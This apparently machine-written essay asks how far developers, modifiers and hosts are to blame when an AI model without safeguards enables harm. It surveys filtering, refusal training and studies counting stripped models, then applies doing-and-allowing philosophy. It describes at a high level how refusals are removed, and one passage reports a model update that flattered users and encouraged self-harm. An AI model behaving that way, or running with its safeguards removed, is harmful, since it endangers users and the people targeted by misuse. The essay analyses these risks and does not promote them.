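# Moral responsibility for releasing AI models with safeguards removed or never added

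## What safeguards are and how models come to lack them

Companies that build large AI models usually add safeguards meant to stop them from helping people do harm. For example, a chatbot may refuse to write a phishing email because its developer trained it to refuse, or because a filter around it caught the request. Some models circulate without safeguards, either because a third party removed them and published the result or because the developer never added any. The question of moral responsibility is whether, and how far, the people who made such a model available are to blame when someone else uses it to do harm.

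A safeguard is any measure that makes a model less likely to help with harm. It matters whether the measure is part of the model itself. A model consists of weights, numerical values that its developer sets through training and that determine its output for a given input. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that users reach a closed model only through its developer's interface, and that the developer can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of scientists, says the best open-weight models are now less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a person who wants a model without safeguards no longer has to use a weak one.

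### Where safeguards sit

The earliest safeguard developers can apply is filtering the training data. A model learns most of what it knows from a huge body of text or images, and developers can remove the parts that teach something dangerous, such as virology papers or the nude images that would let an image generator produce sexual deepfakes. Filtering is hard because the datasets are vast, filters make mistakes, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on context. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, write that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing something offensive.

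Next, the developer trains the model in how to behave. Usually, human raters score the model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer, so that it learns, among other things, to decline certain requests. Developers also attack their own models with trick questions and train them to keep refusing. This training adds refusals without removing what the model already knows, so a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still have the chemistry in its weights. A model trained on filtered data may never have learned it.

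Filters sit outside the model, in the hosting company's software. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US government report on open weights, distinguishes content filters, which stop prohibited material from reaching the user, from blocklists of forbidden words, phrases and topics, and from prompt shields, which are meant to catch attempts to get around the other two. The host can also limit who uses the model and how, by requiring an account, checking identities, watching for misuse and cutting people off.

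No single safeguard works reliably, so developers combine several, but even these can fail. Bengio and colleagues report that in tests, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Any estimate of the danger added by releasing a model without safeguards therefore has to compare it with a model that is harder to misuse, but can still be misused.

### What survives once the weights are public

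Filters and access limits are the first safeguards lost when a model's weights are released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, because a filter is a separate program that people running the weights on their own machine can leave off. Identity checks and monitoring also fail, because no operator stands between the user and the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, reach the same view. Their agreement carries some weight, because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models and has no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

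Trained refusals come with a model's weights, but a person who can alter the weights can undo them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a fully open multilingual model, argues that refusals offer no assurance after release, and so measures what the model can do without them. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that with enough effort, someone can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make this difficult. Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary customisation, with harmless data and no bad intent, weakened a model's safety training. A person may therefore publish a weakened model without knowing it, which matters in judging blame.

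Filtering training data looks like the most durable safeguard, though how durable is in dispute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims by an international group of experts, cites a model with filtered training data that was more than ten times as resistant to acquiring dangerous biological knowledge after release as models protected only by later training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models. The models became worse at handling viral proteins but no worse at handling others, and restoring the lost ability took more resources in larger models. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines an influential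 filtering experiment and concludes that filtering itself may have contributed little or nothing to the resistance. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using the withheld information if a user supplies it.

Developers report little work on any of this. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten open-weight model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. They found at least a brief mention of selecting data for safety in six, but no mention in any of training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI had published tests of deliberately altered versions. They warn that developers may have done work they did not mention.

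### Four ways a model without safeguards reaches users

A releaser is whoever makes a model available to others, and releasers differ in what they do and in how much control they keep.

The best-known route starts with a modifier, who takes another developer's open-weight model, deliberately removes its safeguards and publishes the resulting "stripped model". Redistributors then repackage it without changing how it behaves, often compressing it so that it can run on a home computer. Most modifiers and redistributors appear to be individuals or small teams, though commercial services also commission and sell stripped models.

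Other models never had safeguards. The clearest examples come from biology, where researchers build specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins and commonly publish the weights. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the report with that title, reports that only 3% of 375 surveyed biological AI tools have any safeguards. It also reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that well over half of those are fully open. Some of the tools without safeguards may be too narrow or too weak to need them, in which case their developers neglected nothing. The moral question concerns the tools with high potential for misuse.

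A company may also loosen the safeguards in a product that it hosts itself, by relaxing a filter or changing how it trains the model to respond. The company can still see how people use the model, and it can reverse the change. OpenAI's update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 shows why this control matters, although the fault was an unwanted side effect rather than a deliberate loosening. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file but could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

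Finally, a company may give a less restricted version to vetted users only. The Apertus developers make versions of each release candidate with the safeguards removed and give outside evaluators access to them, so that outsiders can test what the model would do if misused. Z.AI instead used vetting to stage the release of its GLM-5.3 model. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of good practice, but Z.AI co-wrote their framework, so it is partly assessing itself. In both cases, early access was limited to a small group of people known to the developer, whereas an anonymous download limits neither how many people get the model nor who they are.

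### How common stripped models are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, September 2026) gives the most detailed recent count. The company's researchers searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for 55 telltale terms, some Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 known producers had posted. They collected 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that hold a model's files). An AI classifier then sorted the candidates in a single pass and discarded 30% as irrelevant. The remainder included 3,471 original stripped models from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 for every original.

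Modifying models and copying them were largely separate activities. More than a thousand accounts published models with their safeguards removed, and most published only one, while three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. Only 24% of the modifiers also redistributed models. Modifiers published roughly 89 originals a month until late 2025, and roughly 338 a month after software made the work easier.

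10a Labs ran a similar search on GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The malicious class covers tools for hacking, fraud and malware, but also the looser category of content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The ambiguous class covers everything else. Across both classes, 37% of the applications are general chatbots and 16% are document-processing tools. The classes describe what an application seems to be for, not how many people it has harmed.

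10a Labs acknowledges weaknesses in its method. No human checked the classifier's decisions against a known sample, so its error rate is unknown. The search covered two public websites and missed private channels and several other hosts, including Chinese ones. The study counted repositories, so the same weights can appear more than once. The totals are good evidence that the practice is large and growing, but they are an unreliable measure of its exact size.

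An earlier study, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 Hugging Face accounts up to 9 September 2025. This total is not directly comparable with 10a Labs' 3,471 because it includes both originals and repackaged copies. The nearest equivalent from 10a Labs is the sum of its two counts, about 11,600. Sokhansanj's data also reach back before 2024, and the search terms included "roleplay", which may have picked up some models whose safeguards nobody had removed. The study covers only language models and leaves out most image generators, whose misuse for deepfakes follows a different pattern.

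Sokhansanj could also track downloads, which totaled about 43.1 million. By comparison, a single popular model with its safeguards in place had 38.4 million downloads at the time, and Hugging Face hosted more than two million models. The number of downloads also doesn't equal the number of users, because a user who moves to a new machine may download the same file again.

Sokhansanj tested whether the label meant anything by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied, wholly or in part, with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, from an earlier draft.) The sample of 20 is small and favoured recent and larger models, but the choice of models is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The results also show that having safeguards is a matter of degree.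 The modified models still refused a fair number of requests, and one of the unmodified models, a DeepSeek release, complied with 39%.

### What "responsible" can mean

People who ask whether whoever released a model is responsible for a crime may be asking any of four questions, and an ordinary case shows how the answers can differ. Maria props open the street door of her block of flats so that a friend can get in later. A thief walks in and takes a neighbour's bicycle.

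Maria is causally responsible for the theft because propping the door open was part of how it came about. This is a matter of fact, and it would hold even if she could not have known that thieves were about. Whether she acted wrongly is a separate question. She probably did, because the neighbours rely on the lock and she could have gone down to open the door instead. If she had propped it open for an ambulance crew, she would have done the right thing, even though the bicycle would still have been stolen.

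Blameworthiness is the degree to which she deserves blame, which depends on what she knew, what she wanted and what others could fairly expect of her. If the caretaker had mistakenly told her that a second locked door protected the hall, she would have a good excuse for doing something she ought not to have done. If she had read a notice about recent thefts that morning, she would have very little excuse. Legal liability is what a court would make her answer for. A strict clause in her lease might oblige her to pay for the bicycle even if she was blameless, or a court might find that she owes nothing even if her neighbours are right to be angry.

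Finally, suppose no thief had come. Maria would have caused no loss, but leaving the door open would have been just as careless. Similarly, a modifier may have acted wrongly even if nobody ever misuses the stripped model and no harm results. A developer whose careful safeguards fail in a way no one could have foreseen may have contributed to a harm without deserving blame.

The law on AI releases is of limited help in judging moral responsibility. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Tse and colleagues describe it, a modifier legally becomes a "provider" when the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule allocates regulatory duties, so whether a modifier meets the threshold doesn't settle whether they deserve blame. Tse and colleagues also consider it unsettled who is responsible for harm when someone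 modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls this unclear.

### The order of the questions

Anyone judging a particular release does best to ask first whether the releaser did harm, allowed it, or removed a barrier to it. If the model never had safeguards, this includes asking whether the developer had a duty to add them. The next step is to consider the user's role, since a user's free decision to commit a crime may take some of the blame off the person who supplied the means. After that, it is necessary to estimate how much difference the release made, because the same user might have found an equally capable model elsewhere within minutes.

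These questions concern the act and its effects. The next question is what the releaser intended and foresaw, which mainly affects how much blame is due. Anyone judging the release needs some idea of the risk before weighing the reasons offered for it, such as research or freedom from a company's control, because nobody can tell whether a benefit justified a danger of unknown size. The last step is to divide responsibility among the developer, the modifier, the redistributors, the hosting site and the user, and to ask what each owes once the harm is done.

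## Classifying the removal of a safeguard

Someone who removes the safeguards from a model and publishes it does not commit the frauds that others then commit with it, but does more than stand by while they happen. Philosophers have debated such intermediate cases since the late 1960s, mostly using examples about boulders, nets and life-support machines. The debate matters for model releases because of a widely held view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If that view is right, the releaser needs stronger reasons if removing the safeguards counts as doing harm than if it counts as allowing it.

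*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey by the philosopher Fiona Woollard, illustrates the view with a rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. The worker sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If the worker stops to free him, the two men will die, and intuitively the worker may drive on. Now suppose the boulder is blocking the road, and the worker can get through only by pushing it onto the third man. One man dies and two live in both versions, but intuitively the worker may not push the boulder, because saving two lives is a good enough reason to allow a death but not to cause one.

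Suppose a model with its safeguards removed would help security researchers find flaws in software, but criminals would also use it to defraud people. The benefit to research may be enough to justify publishing the model if the modifier merely allows the fraud, but it would have to be much larger if the modifier does the harm, and perhaps no realistic benefit would be large enough.

Whether removing a safeguard counts as doing harm or allowing it affects how easily the release can be justified more than how much blame the modifier deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* attributes this point to Warren Quinn, who compared two break-ins. The police need less of a reason to enter someone's home without permission than an ordinary citizen does, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad. Similarly, a modifier who only allows harm may find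 it easier to justify the release, but if the release is unjustified, the modifier may deserve as much blame as someone who did the harm. Quinn thought that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on this distinction.

Some philosophers deny that the distinction matters. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who comes to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches. Rachels saw no moral difference between them. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), Persson and Savulescu also reject the idea that killing is harder to justify than letting die. Anyone who agrees can assess the size of the risk and the reasons for taking it without first classifying the release.

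The distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't depend on intention or certainty. A driver who runs someone over by accident has killed that person without meaning to, while a relative who deliberately lets a child drown in order to inherit has only allowed the death. A poisoner whose doses had a one-in-five chance of failing has still killed the victim if they work. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and releases it therefore can't argue that the release merely allowed harm because it only made harm more likely.

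### Foot's four relations

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, distinguished the ways a person can be related to a sequence of events that leads to a harm, such as a cart rolling down a hill and injuring someone. Pushing the cart initiates the sequence, and giving it another shove as it slows down sustains it. Moving a rock that would have stopped the cart enables the sequence to continue. Someone who could put a rock in its way but doesn't forbears to prevent the harm. Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing as allowing it.

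This division differs from the one between action and inaction. Moving the rock is an action, but Foot classed it as allowing. She also thought that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled.

The obvious way to apply Foot's scheme to a stripped model is to treat the user's criminal plan as the rolling cart and the model's refusals as the rock. The modifier then enables the harm, and so only allows it. Many people will find that verdict too mild. Whether they are right depends on why Foot thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm mattered.

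She explained this by distinguishing negative rights, which are rights against interference, from positive rights, which are rights to help. Negative rights are generally stronger, which is why murdering someone for the price of a winter coat is worse than buying the coat with money one might have given to Oxfam. Interfering with someone interrupts the course of events and starts a new sequence, so someone who violates a negative right does harm rather than merely allowing it.

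Quinn tried to show why negative rights should be stronger. He argued that if other people could rightly injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his own body. It would belong to the community, to be used for the greatest overall benefit. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that some rights must take priority over others. Ranking children's rights above adults' rights, or the reverse, would also meet that requirement, so Quinn's argument doesn't explain what is special about freedom from interference.

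Woollard's 2015 book *Doing and Allowing Harm* tries to fill the gap. According to Blair (*Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, 2015), the book's argument starts from what it means for something to belong to a person. A car isn't really mine if others may take it whenever they like, or if I have to check each morning whether somebody needs it more. Bodies and belongings therefore need both a rule against harming them and a permission not to hand them over every time doing so would prevent harm to someone else.

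Both sides can use this argument about a stripped model. Victims can say that the harm was to their money, reputation or bodies, which others had no right to interfere with. Modifiers can say that the copy on their own computer is theirs to use, and that a duty to leave its refusals in place would force them to use their property for the benefit of strangers. But the modifiers' argument supports private use much better than publication, because they can keep control of their own copy without giving copies to everyone else.

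### The safety-net cases

Philosophers test theories of barrier removal on the same few examples. In Burning Building, a person jumps from a burning tower and a firefighter places a free-standing net below, then leaves to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy pulls the net away, and the jumper dies. In Hospital, a doctor has connected a patient to a respirator. Five more patients then arrive who will die without it, and the doctor unplugs the first patient to save them. In Gallows, an innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens it.

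All three agents remove something that was keeping a person alive, but the enemy and the executioner seem to kill, while the doctor seems to let the first patient die. Theories differ over which of these reactions to accept and which to explain away.

Quinn and Jonathan Bennett each offered a test on which all three agents do harm. Quinn asked whether the person's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act, and pulling away a net, unplugging a machine and pulling a lever are all actions. On Bennett's test, a person does harm if few of the ways they could have behaved would have led to it, and allows harm if most of them would have. Someone who pours salt on a slug does harm, because almost anything else they could have done would have left it alive. Leaving the slug in the path of a car only allows its death, since it would have stayed there whatever else the person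 did, with few exceptions. Few of the movements the doctor could have made would have disconnected the patient, so the doctor also does harm.

Hospital is a difficult case for both Quinn and Bennett. Quinn acknowledged that his account might need "special amendments" to handle the active withdrawal of support, but according to Woollard's survey, he never supplied them. Bennett could accept the verdict more easily because he thought the distinction had no moral importance in itself. In his view, killing seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid than letting die, and when the two are equally hard to avoid, they are equally bad.

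Bennett's test also fails when someone else is ready to cause the same harm. Howard-Snyder imagined an assassin, Sassan, who shoots a man knowing that a second assassin will do so if Sassan hesitates. Nearly everything Sassan could do leads to the man's death, so by Bennett's test Sassan merely allows it, even though he fired the fatal shot. Modifiers who say that someone else would have stripped the same model's safeguards are likewise claiming that the harm would have happened anyway. If so, their release may have made less difference, but that does not turn doing harm into allowing it.

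Samuel Rickless holds the opposite view to Quinn and Bennett, that removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm rather than doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment of Burning Building. If a passer-by moves the net to catch five other people, the act no longer looks like killing. Rickless agrees that the executioner in Gallows does harm, but says that this is not really a case of barrier removal. The jumper was already falling when the net was removed, whereas nothing threatened the man on the trapdoor until the executioner started the deadly sequence by pulling the lever.

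In her survey, Woollard answers the point about malice with a pair of cases. A man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. Woollard thinks that if he takes his own net from beneath a stranger, he allows the stranger to die and acts permissibly, but if the net belongs to the stranger, he does harm and acts wrongly. His motive is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Woollard concedes that many people would call it murder if he moved his own net merely to save its expensive frame from the heat. She explains this by arguing that the difference between acting and not acting also has some moral weight, separate from the difference between doing and allowing.

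Woollard's own account therefore classes some removals as doing harm and others as allowing it. A person does harm, in her view, when an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts links their behaviour to it. A positive fact, such as that a car rolled downhill, is substantial. The absence of something usually isn't, so someone who moves a rock from the path of a runaway car normally only allows the crash. But an absence is substantial if it goes against what people normally take for granted, as when a room has no oxygen in it. It is also substantial if the missing barrier belonged to the victim, if its owner had let it protect the victim, or if the victim had some claim to it beyond needing it.

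Others treat barrier removal as a separate category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and thinks it is no worse than allowing harm unless what the victim needed belonged to someone other than the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources, and thinks its moral status depends largely on who had a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call it enabling, but unlike Foot, they do not regard enabling as a form of allowing.

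*Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019) sets out how Barry and Øverland distinguish the three. Someone who pushes a cart into a bystander does harm, because they have acted and a complete causal process runs from the push to the injury. Someone who fails to stop the cart allows harm, because they have not acted and no such process links them to the injury. Someone who moves a rock out of the cart's path enables harm, because they have acted but no complete process runs from them through the cart to the victim. Barry and Øverland argue that people must sacrifice the most to avoid doing harm, less to avoid enabling it, and less still to avoid allowing it. They rely partly on experiments in which people disagreed about how to describe removing a barrier.

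Writers who agree that enabling harm is worse than standing by can still disagree about how much worse it is. Suppose a man can save his own limb from a runaway cart only by moving a rock, and moving it will let a second cart kill someone. Barry and Øverland think moving the rock is clearly wrong, but Woollard does not think this is clear at all.

Woollard and Barry also disagree about ownership. Woollard imagines that Bob, who has a snakebite, must drive to hospital in a car that is shielding another man, Victor, from a boulder. In her view, Bob may take the car if he owns it but not if Victor does, because taking Victor's car would be doing harm. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) replies that both are cases of enabling harm, but that taking Victor's car is worse because it also violates his property rights and because leaving it alone is a smaller sacrifice for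 Bob than giving up the use of his own.

### McMahan's test applied to two releases

Jeff McMahan also thinks that removing a barrier sometimes does harm and sometimes merely allows it, and his test is the easiest to apply to a model. According to *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan, 1993), a person who removes a barrier merely allows harm if they provided it and it either still depends on them to sustain it or is not yet operative, meaning that it has not begun to protect the victim. Otherwise, they do harm.

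In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan (2002) explains the idea with two further cases. In one, a swimmer tries to save a drowning man, who panics and starts to pull him under. The swimmer pushes the man off and swims away. Although the push is a physical act with a fatal result, the swimmer has only stopped rescuing him. In the other, a worker seals a cracked pipe at a chemical factory, then returns years later and removes the seal, and the escaping poison kills someone. Because the seal no longer needed anything from the worker, he destroyed a complete protection rather than merely ceasing to provide one.

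By McMahan's test, removing the refusals from another developer's open-weight model counts as doing harm simply because the modifier did not provide them, just as it does when the enemy pulls away the firefighter's net. The other two factors support the same classification, since the refusals are already in operation and, as part of the weights, work on any computer without further effort from the developer. A developer who publishes a stripped version of its own open-weight model also does harm by this test, like the worker at the factory.

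A modifier who removes a safeguard is usually not acting on the developer's behalf, even if the developer published weights that anyone may alter. McMahan does allow one person to act for another. If a patient depends on a woman's body for life support, and she asks a doctor to flip the switch that disconnects the patient, the doctor allows the patient to die just as she would have. But the doctor is carrying out her decision. A developer who permits alterations in general has not decided that this safeguard should be removed, and most modifiers are pursuing their own plans.

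By contrast, a company that switches off the filter on a model it hosts seems, on these factors alone, to have merely stopped protecting people, like the rescuer who swam away. The company provided the filter, which runs on its machines and needs its staff to maintain it. McMahan also treats protection as continuing aid, rather than as self-sustaining, whenever it draws on resources that properly belong to the provider, even if the provider need do nothing more. This also favors the company.

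That verdict is hard to believe, because the company owns both the filter and the model that people need protection from. A man is in much the same position if he keeps a savage dog behind a gate that he bought and maintains, and then opens the gate. Few people would accept that he merely allows the dog to bite the postman, because the dog is his too, but the three factors imply that he does. Gallows creates the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that McMahan's test may class the executioner as merely allowing a death if the executioner owns the trapdoor.

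In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan says that when the person who withdraws protection also created the threat, the withdrawal is still, in itself, an instance of letting die, but it turns the earlier act into a killing. If a man accidentally knocks someone into deep water and then doesn't pull him out, the knock kills the victim. By the same reasoning, switching off the filter allows harm, and putting the model online becomes the act that does the harm. The distinction helps the company little, since it performed both acts. McMahan's 1993 formula leads more directly to a similar conclusion, because it covers only agents who are not causally responsible for the victim's need for protection.

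The company could argue that the threat comes from the user, who wanted to commit fraud before the model existed. This is fair when the user was already dangerous, as with a practised fraudster who uses the model to correct spelling. But someone who could not have carried out an attack without the model's help was much less dangerous before, so the company supplied a large part of that threat. A separate business that filters the output of other companies' models, and later stops, has a much better claim to have merely withdrawn its help.

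McMahan's answer also fits the company imperfectly because the dangerous act in his examples is in the past, whereas a hosted model generates each harmful answer anew on the company's own machines after the filter is removed. Quinn's account fits this case better. He imagined a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought that the passenger kills, although he does nothing, because the train acts as his agent. A company does something similar when it leaves an unfiltered model running because it wants the business that harmful requests bring.

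Even if the company is only letting its own earlier act turn out badly, that is worse than an ordinary failure to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Jason Hanna in which a woman has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the person who is about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Intuitively, she must give the warning, even though four more people will die. But she may not run over an unconscious man to deliver it, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Her duty to warn is therefore stronger than a duty to rescue but weaker than the duty not to kill. By the same reasoning, a company that finds people being hurt by its unfiltered model should restore the filter before it works on other good causes.

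Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because people sometimes act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. A school that gives pupils access to a chatbot because it has a filter relies on the company to keep the filter in place. If the company removes it without telling anyone, the pupils may be worse off than if the company had never offered one, since the school might then have chosen something else.

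Persson and Savulescu raise a more basic objection. They point out that resources which "properly belong" to someone are resources that person may rightfully use. If a withdrawal counts as letting die because the provider was entitled to withdraw, it is circular to argue that the withdrawal was permissible because it was only letting die. A company reasons this way if it says that the filter is its own, that switching it off therefore merely allows harm, and that it therefore needs only a modest reason to do so. Calling the filter its own already assumes much of the freedom to switch it off that the company is trying to establish.

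### Whether the release removes a barrier or supplies a weapon

All this assumes that stripping a model of its safeguards removes a barrier. This is true of the company's filter, which stood between users and the model and, once removed, is gone for everyone who uses that service.

It fits a modifier's release much less well. A modifier who publishes a copy without the safeguards adds a new model and leaves the original available, refusing the same requests as before, whereas the enemy takes away the only net. The modifier is less like Maria, who propped open the street door, than like a neighbour who cuts extra keys and leaves them on the pavement, since the lock still keeps out everyone who has no key.

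Releasing a stripped copy makes it easier to find a capable model that will not refuse. One could call this removing a barrier, if the barrier is the general difficulty of finding such a model rather than the refusals in a particular file. But by the same reasoning, an arms dealer removes a barrier by making guns easier to get, as does anyone who supplies something dangerous. Calling a release the removal of a barrier then no longer distinguishes it from supplying a weapon.

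Redistributors give a further reason to prefer the comparison with a weapon. They copy and compress models that somebody else has already stripped of refusals. They seem to share in the wrong, since a user gets the same help from a repackaged copy as from the modifier's original. But they remove no refusals themselves, so taking away a barrier doesn't explain their part in it.

When someone strips the safeguards from a model, it should not matter morally whether their software takes something out of the model or puts something in. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger removes a barrier inside the mechanism. We still say that someone who shoots a person dead has killed them, not merely stopped preventing their death.

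Philosophers who discuss supplying a means have mostly considered a particular recipient. In *The Morality of Assisting Others to Die*, McMahan considers a doctor who gives a patient a lethal drug that the patient then takes. The doctor facilitates the patient's act rather than killing the patient, and the moral status of the help comes mainly from that of the act. Barry's example, in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, is a rich country that sells arms to a dictator who uses them to terrorise the population. He says that the seller contributes to the harm by enabling it, and that knowingly giving others the means to do harm is a "particularly problematic" way of contributing.

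The doctor knows the patient and the purpose, and the arms seller knows the regime, but a modifier who releases a model publicly gives it to thousands of strangers. Most of them may do nothing wrong with it, and the modifier usually knows only that some will. This makes the release less bad than selling arms to a known killer, but not innocent, because the modifier has chosen a method of supply that rules out knowing who the recipients are.

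### What the theories imply about a supplied model

Quinn's and Bennett's tests both class uploading a stripped model as doing harm, whether the case is described in terms of a barrier or a weapon. Quinn's test does so because uploading is an action, and Bennett's because most of the other things the modifier could have done would not have put such a model into circulation. For Quinn, this classification means that the victims' stronger rights are at stake, so the modifier needs correspondingly strong reasons. Bennett gives the classification no moral weight of its own. He instead holds against the modifier how easy it was to leave the file unpublished.

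The change affects Foot's scheme most. Foot defined enabling as removing an obstacle and classed it as a kind of allowing, and only for that reason did the modifier not count as doing harm. A modifier who supplies a weapon has neither removed an obstacle nor simply failed to prevent something. The modifier must then have initiated or sustained the harmful sequence, and both count as doing harm, unless the user's own decision starts the sequence and the model is merely one of the conditions for it.

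Rickless would face the same choice, and his treatment of Gallows suggests that the answer depends on the user. If a user was already trying to defraud people and only the model's refusals were stopping them, a threat was under way before the release, as it was for the falling jumper. If the user thought of fraud only because the stripped model was available, there was no earlier threat, and the modifier is closer to the executioner. A single release will reach both kinds of user, so Rickless's approach may not classify it in just one way.

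Barry and Øverland draw a similar line in physical terms. In their view, someone who moves a rock from the path of a rolling cart enables the injury, but someone who moves a rock holding a stationary cart in place does harm, by releasing stored energy. The stationary cart is a weak comparison for a model whose dangerous abilities remain in its weights behind its refusals, because the model does nothing until someone uses it and physical energy is a poor guide to causation by software. Woollard objects that an account based on energy can't cover even a bank transfer or the passing of a law, though either can be part of an unbroken sequence. It is safer to rely on what Barry says about supplying arms, which makes the modifier an enabler of harm, and one of the worse ones.

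On McMahan's view of assistance, whether a release is wrong depends on what it assists. If it is wrong to commit a fraud, it is at least presumptively wrong to supply someone with the means to commit it. But a public release assists many different acts, and 10a Labs classed three-quarters of the applications it found as ambiguous, not malicious. McMahan developed his principle for a case with one doctor and one patient, and it doesn't explain how to weigh many harmless uses against a few terrible ones. Doing so requires estimating the harms and benefits.

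Woollard's account gives a firmer answer for the modifier than for the company. The modifier uploads a file, a user downloads it, and the model produces the text of a fraud. These are all positive facts, so the chain contains no missing barrier whose ownership would matter. The modifier therefore does harm unless the user's choice breaks the chain. When the company switches off its filter, the chain does contain a missing barrier, and that barrier belonged to the company. Switching it off counts as doing harm only if the victims had some claim to the filter beyond needing it, or if its absence goes against what people normally take for granted. A public promise to keep the filter might give them such a claim.

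People's expectations of AI models are still changing. Woollard herself argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to those who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet exist. Blair shows why this is a weakness, using Woollard's example of a woman who removes the brake cable from her car and so causes a thief's death. Woollard counts this as doing harm because people expect cars to have brakes. If everyone in the neighbourhood did the same, the missing cable would surprise no one, and the woman would merely have allowed the death. Similarly, if companies commonly ran their models without filters, each company that switched one off would have done less wrong simply because others had done it first. That can't be right, since the victims would be no safer.

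Hanser's and Hall's categories apply to the company but hardly at all to the modifier, because releasing an extra copy of a model denies nobody anything. A company that switches off its filter may deny people a protection or prevent it from saving them, and Hanser and Hall would then ask whose protection it was. Barry and Øverland's category covers both releasers, because they define enabling by the agent's action and the incomplete causal process, not by the loss of a resource. Their account also has the most practical consequence, which is that the modifier and the company must each give up more to avoid the harm than a bystander would have to. A modifier who stands to lose only some downloads and a little prestige can hardly say that holding the model back is too great a sacrifice.

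## Judging a safeguard that was never added

A developer who never trained a model to refuse has not removed a safeguard, so the four treatments of barrier removal don't apply. Such a developer may argue that failing to add a protection is a lesser fault than removing one, or no fault at all. This argument relies on the doubtful assumption that releasing a model without safeguards is only a failure to act.

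### Standing by, and selling a car without brakes

Suppose a company has a good method for training models to refuse harmful requests but doesn't share it, and a competitor's model later helps someone commit fraud. The company has stood by, since it neither made that model nor helped spread it. A manufacturer that sells a car without brakes has done more than fail to fit them, because it also built and sold the car.

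*The Causal and the Moral* (Sartorio, 2003), a thesis on causation and responsibility, describes a man who has swallowed poison and will die unless he gets an antidote within a second. Someone who could give him the antidote gives him a placebo instead. Sartorio argues that the man dies because he didn't get the antidote, and that the placebo matters only because giving it ruled the antidote out. The example suggests that we can distinguish failing to prevent a harm from helping to cause it by asking what would have happened if the person had done nothing at all. The poisoned man would still have died. But if the manufacturer of a car without brakes had done nothing, the car would not have been on the road, and if the developer of a model without safeguards had done nothing, a fraudster who used it would not have had that model.

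In *The New Trolley Problem*, an article on driverless cars, Woollard argues that people can do harm through their belongings even without acting. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, the driver does harm, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. By contrast, if a man sees a log rolling towards his enemy and could stop it with a large stone but doesn't, he only allows the injury, even though he wants it to happen.

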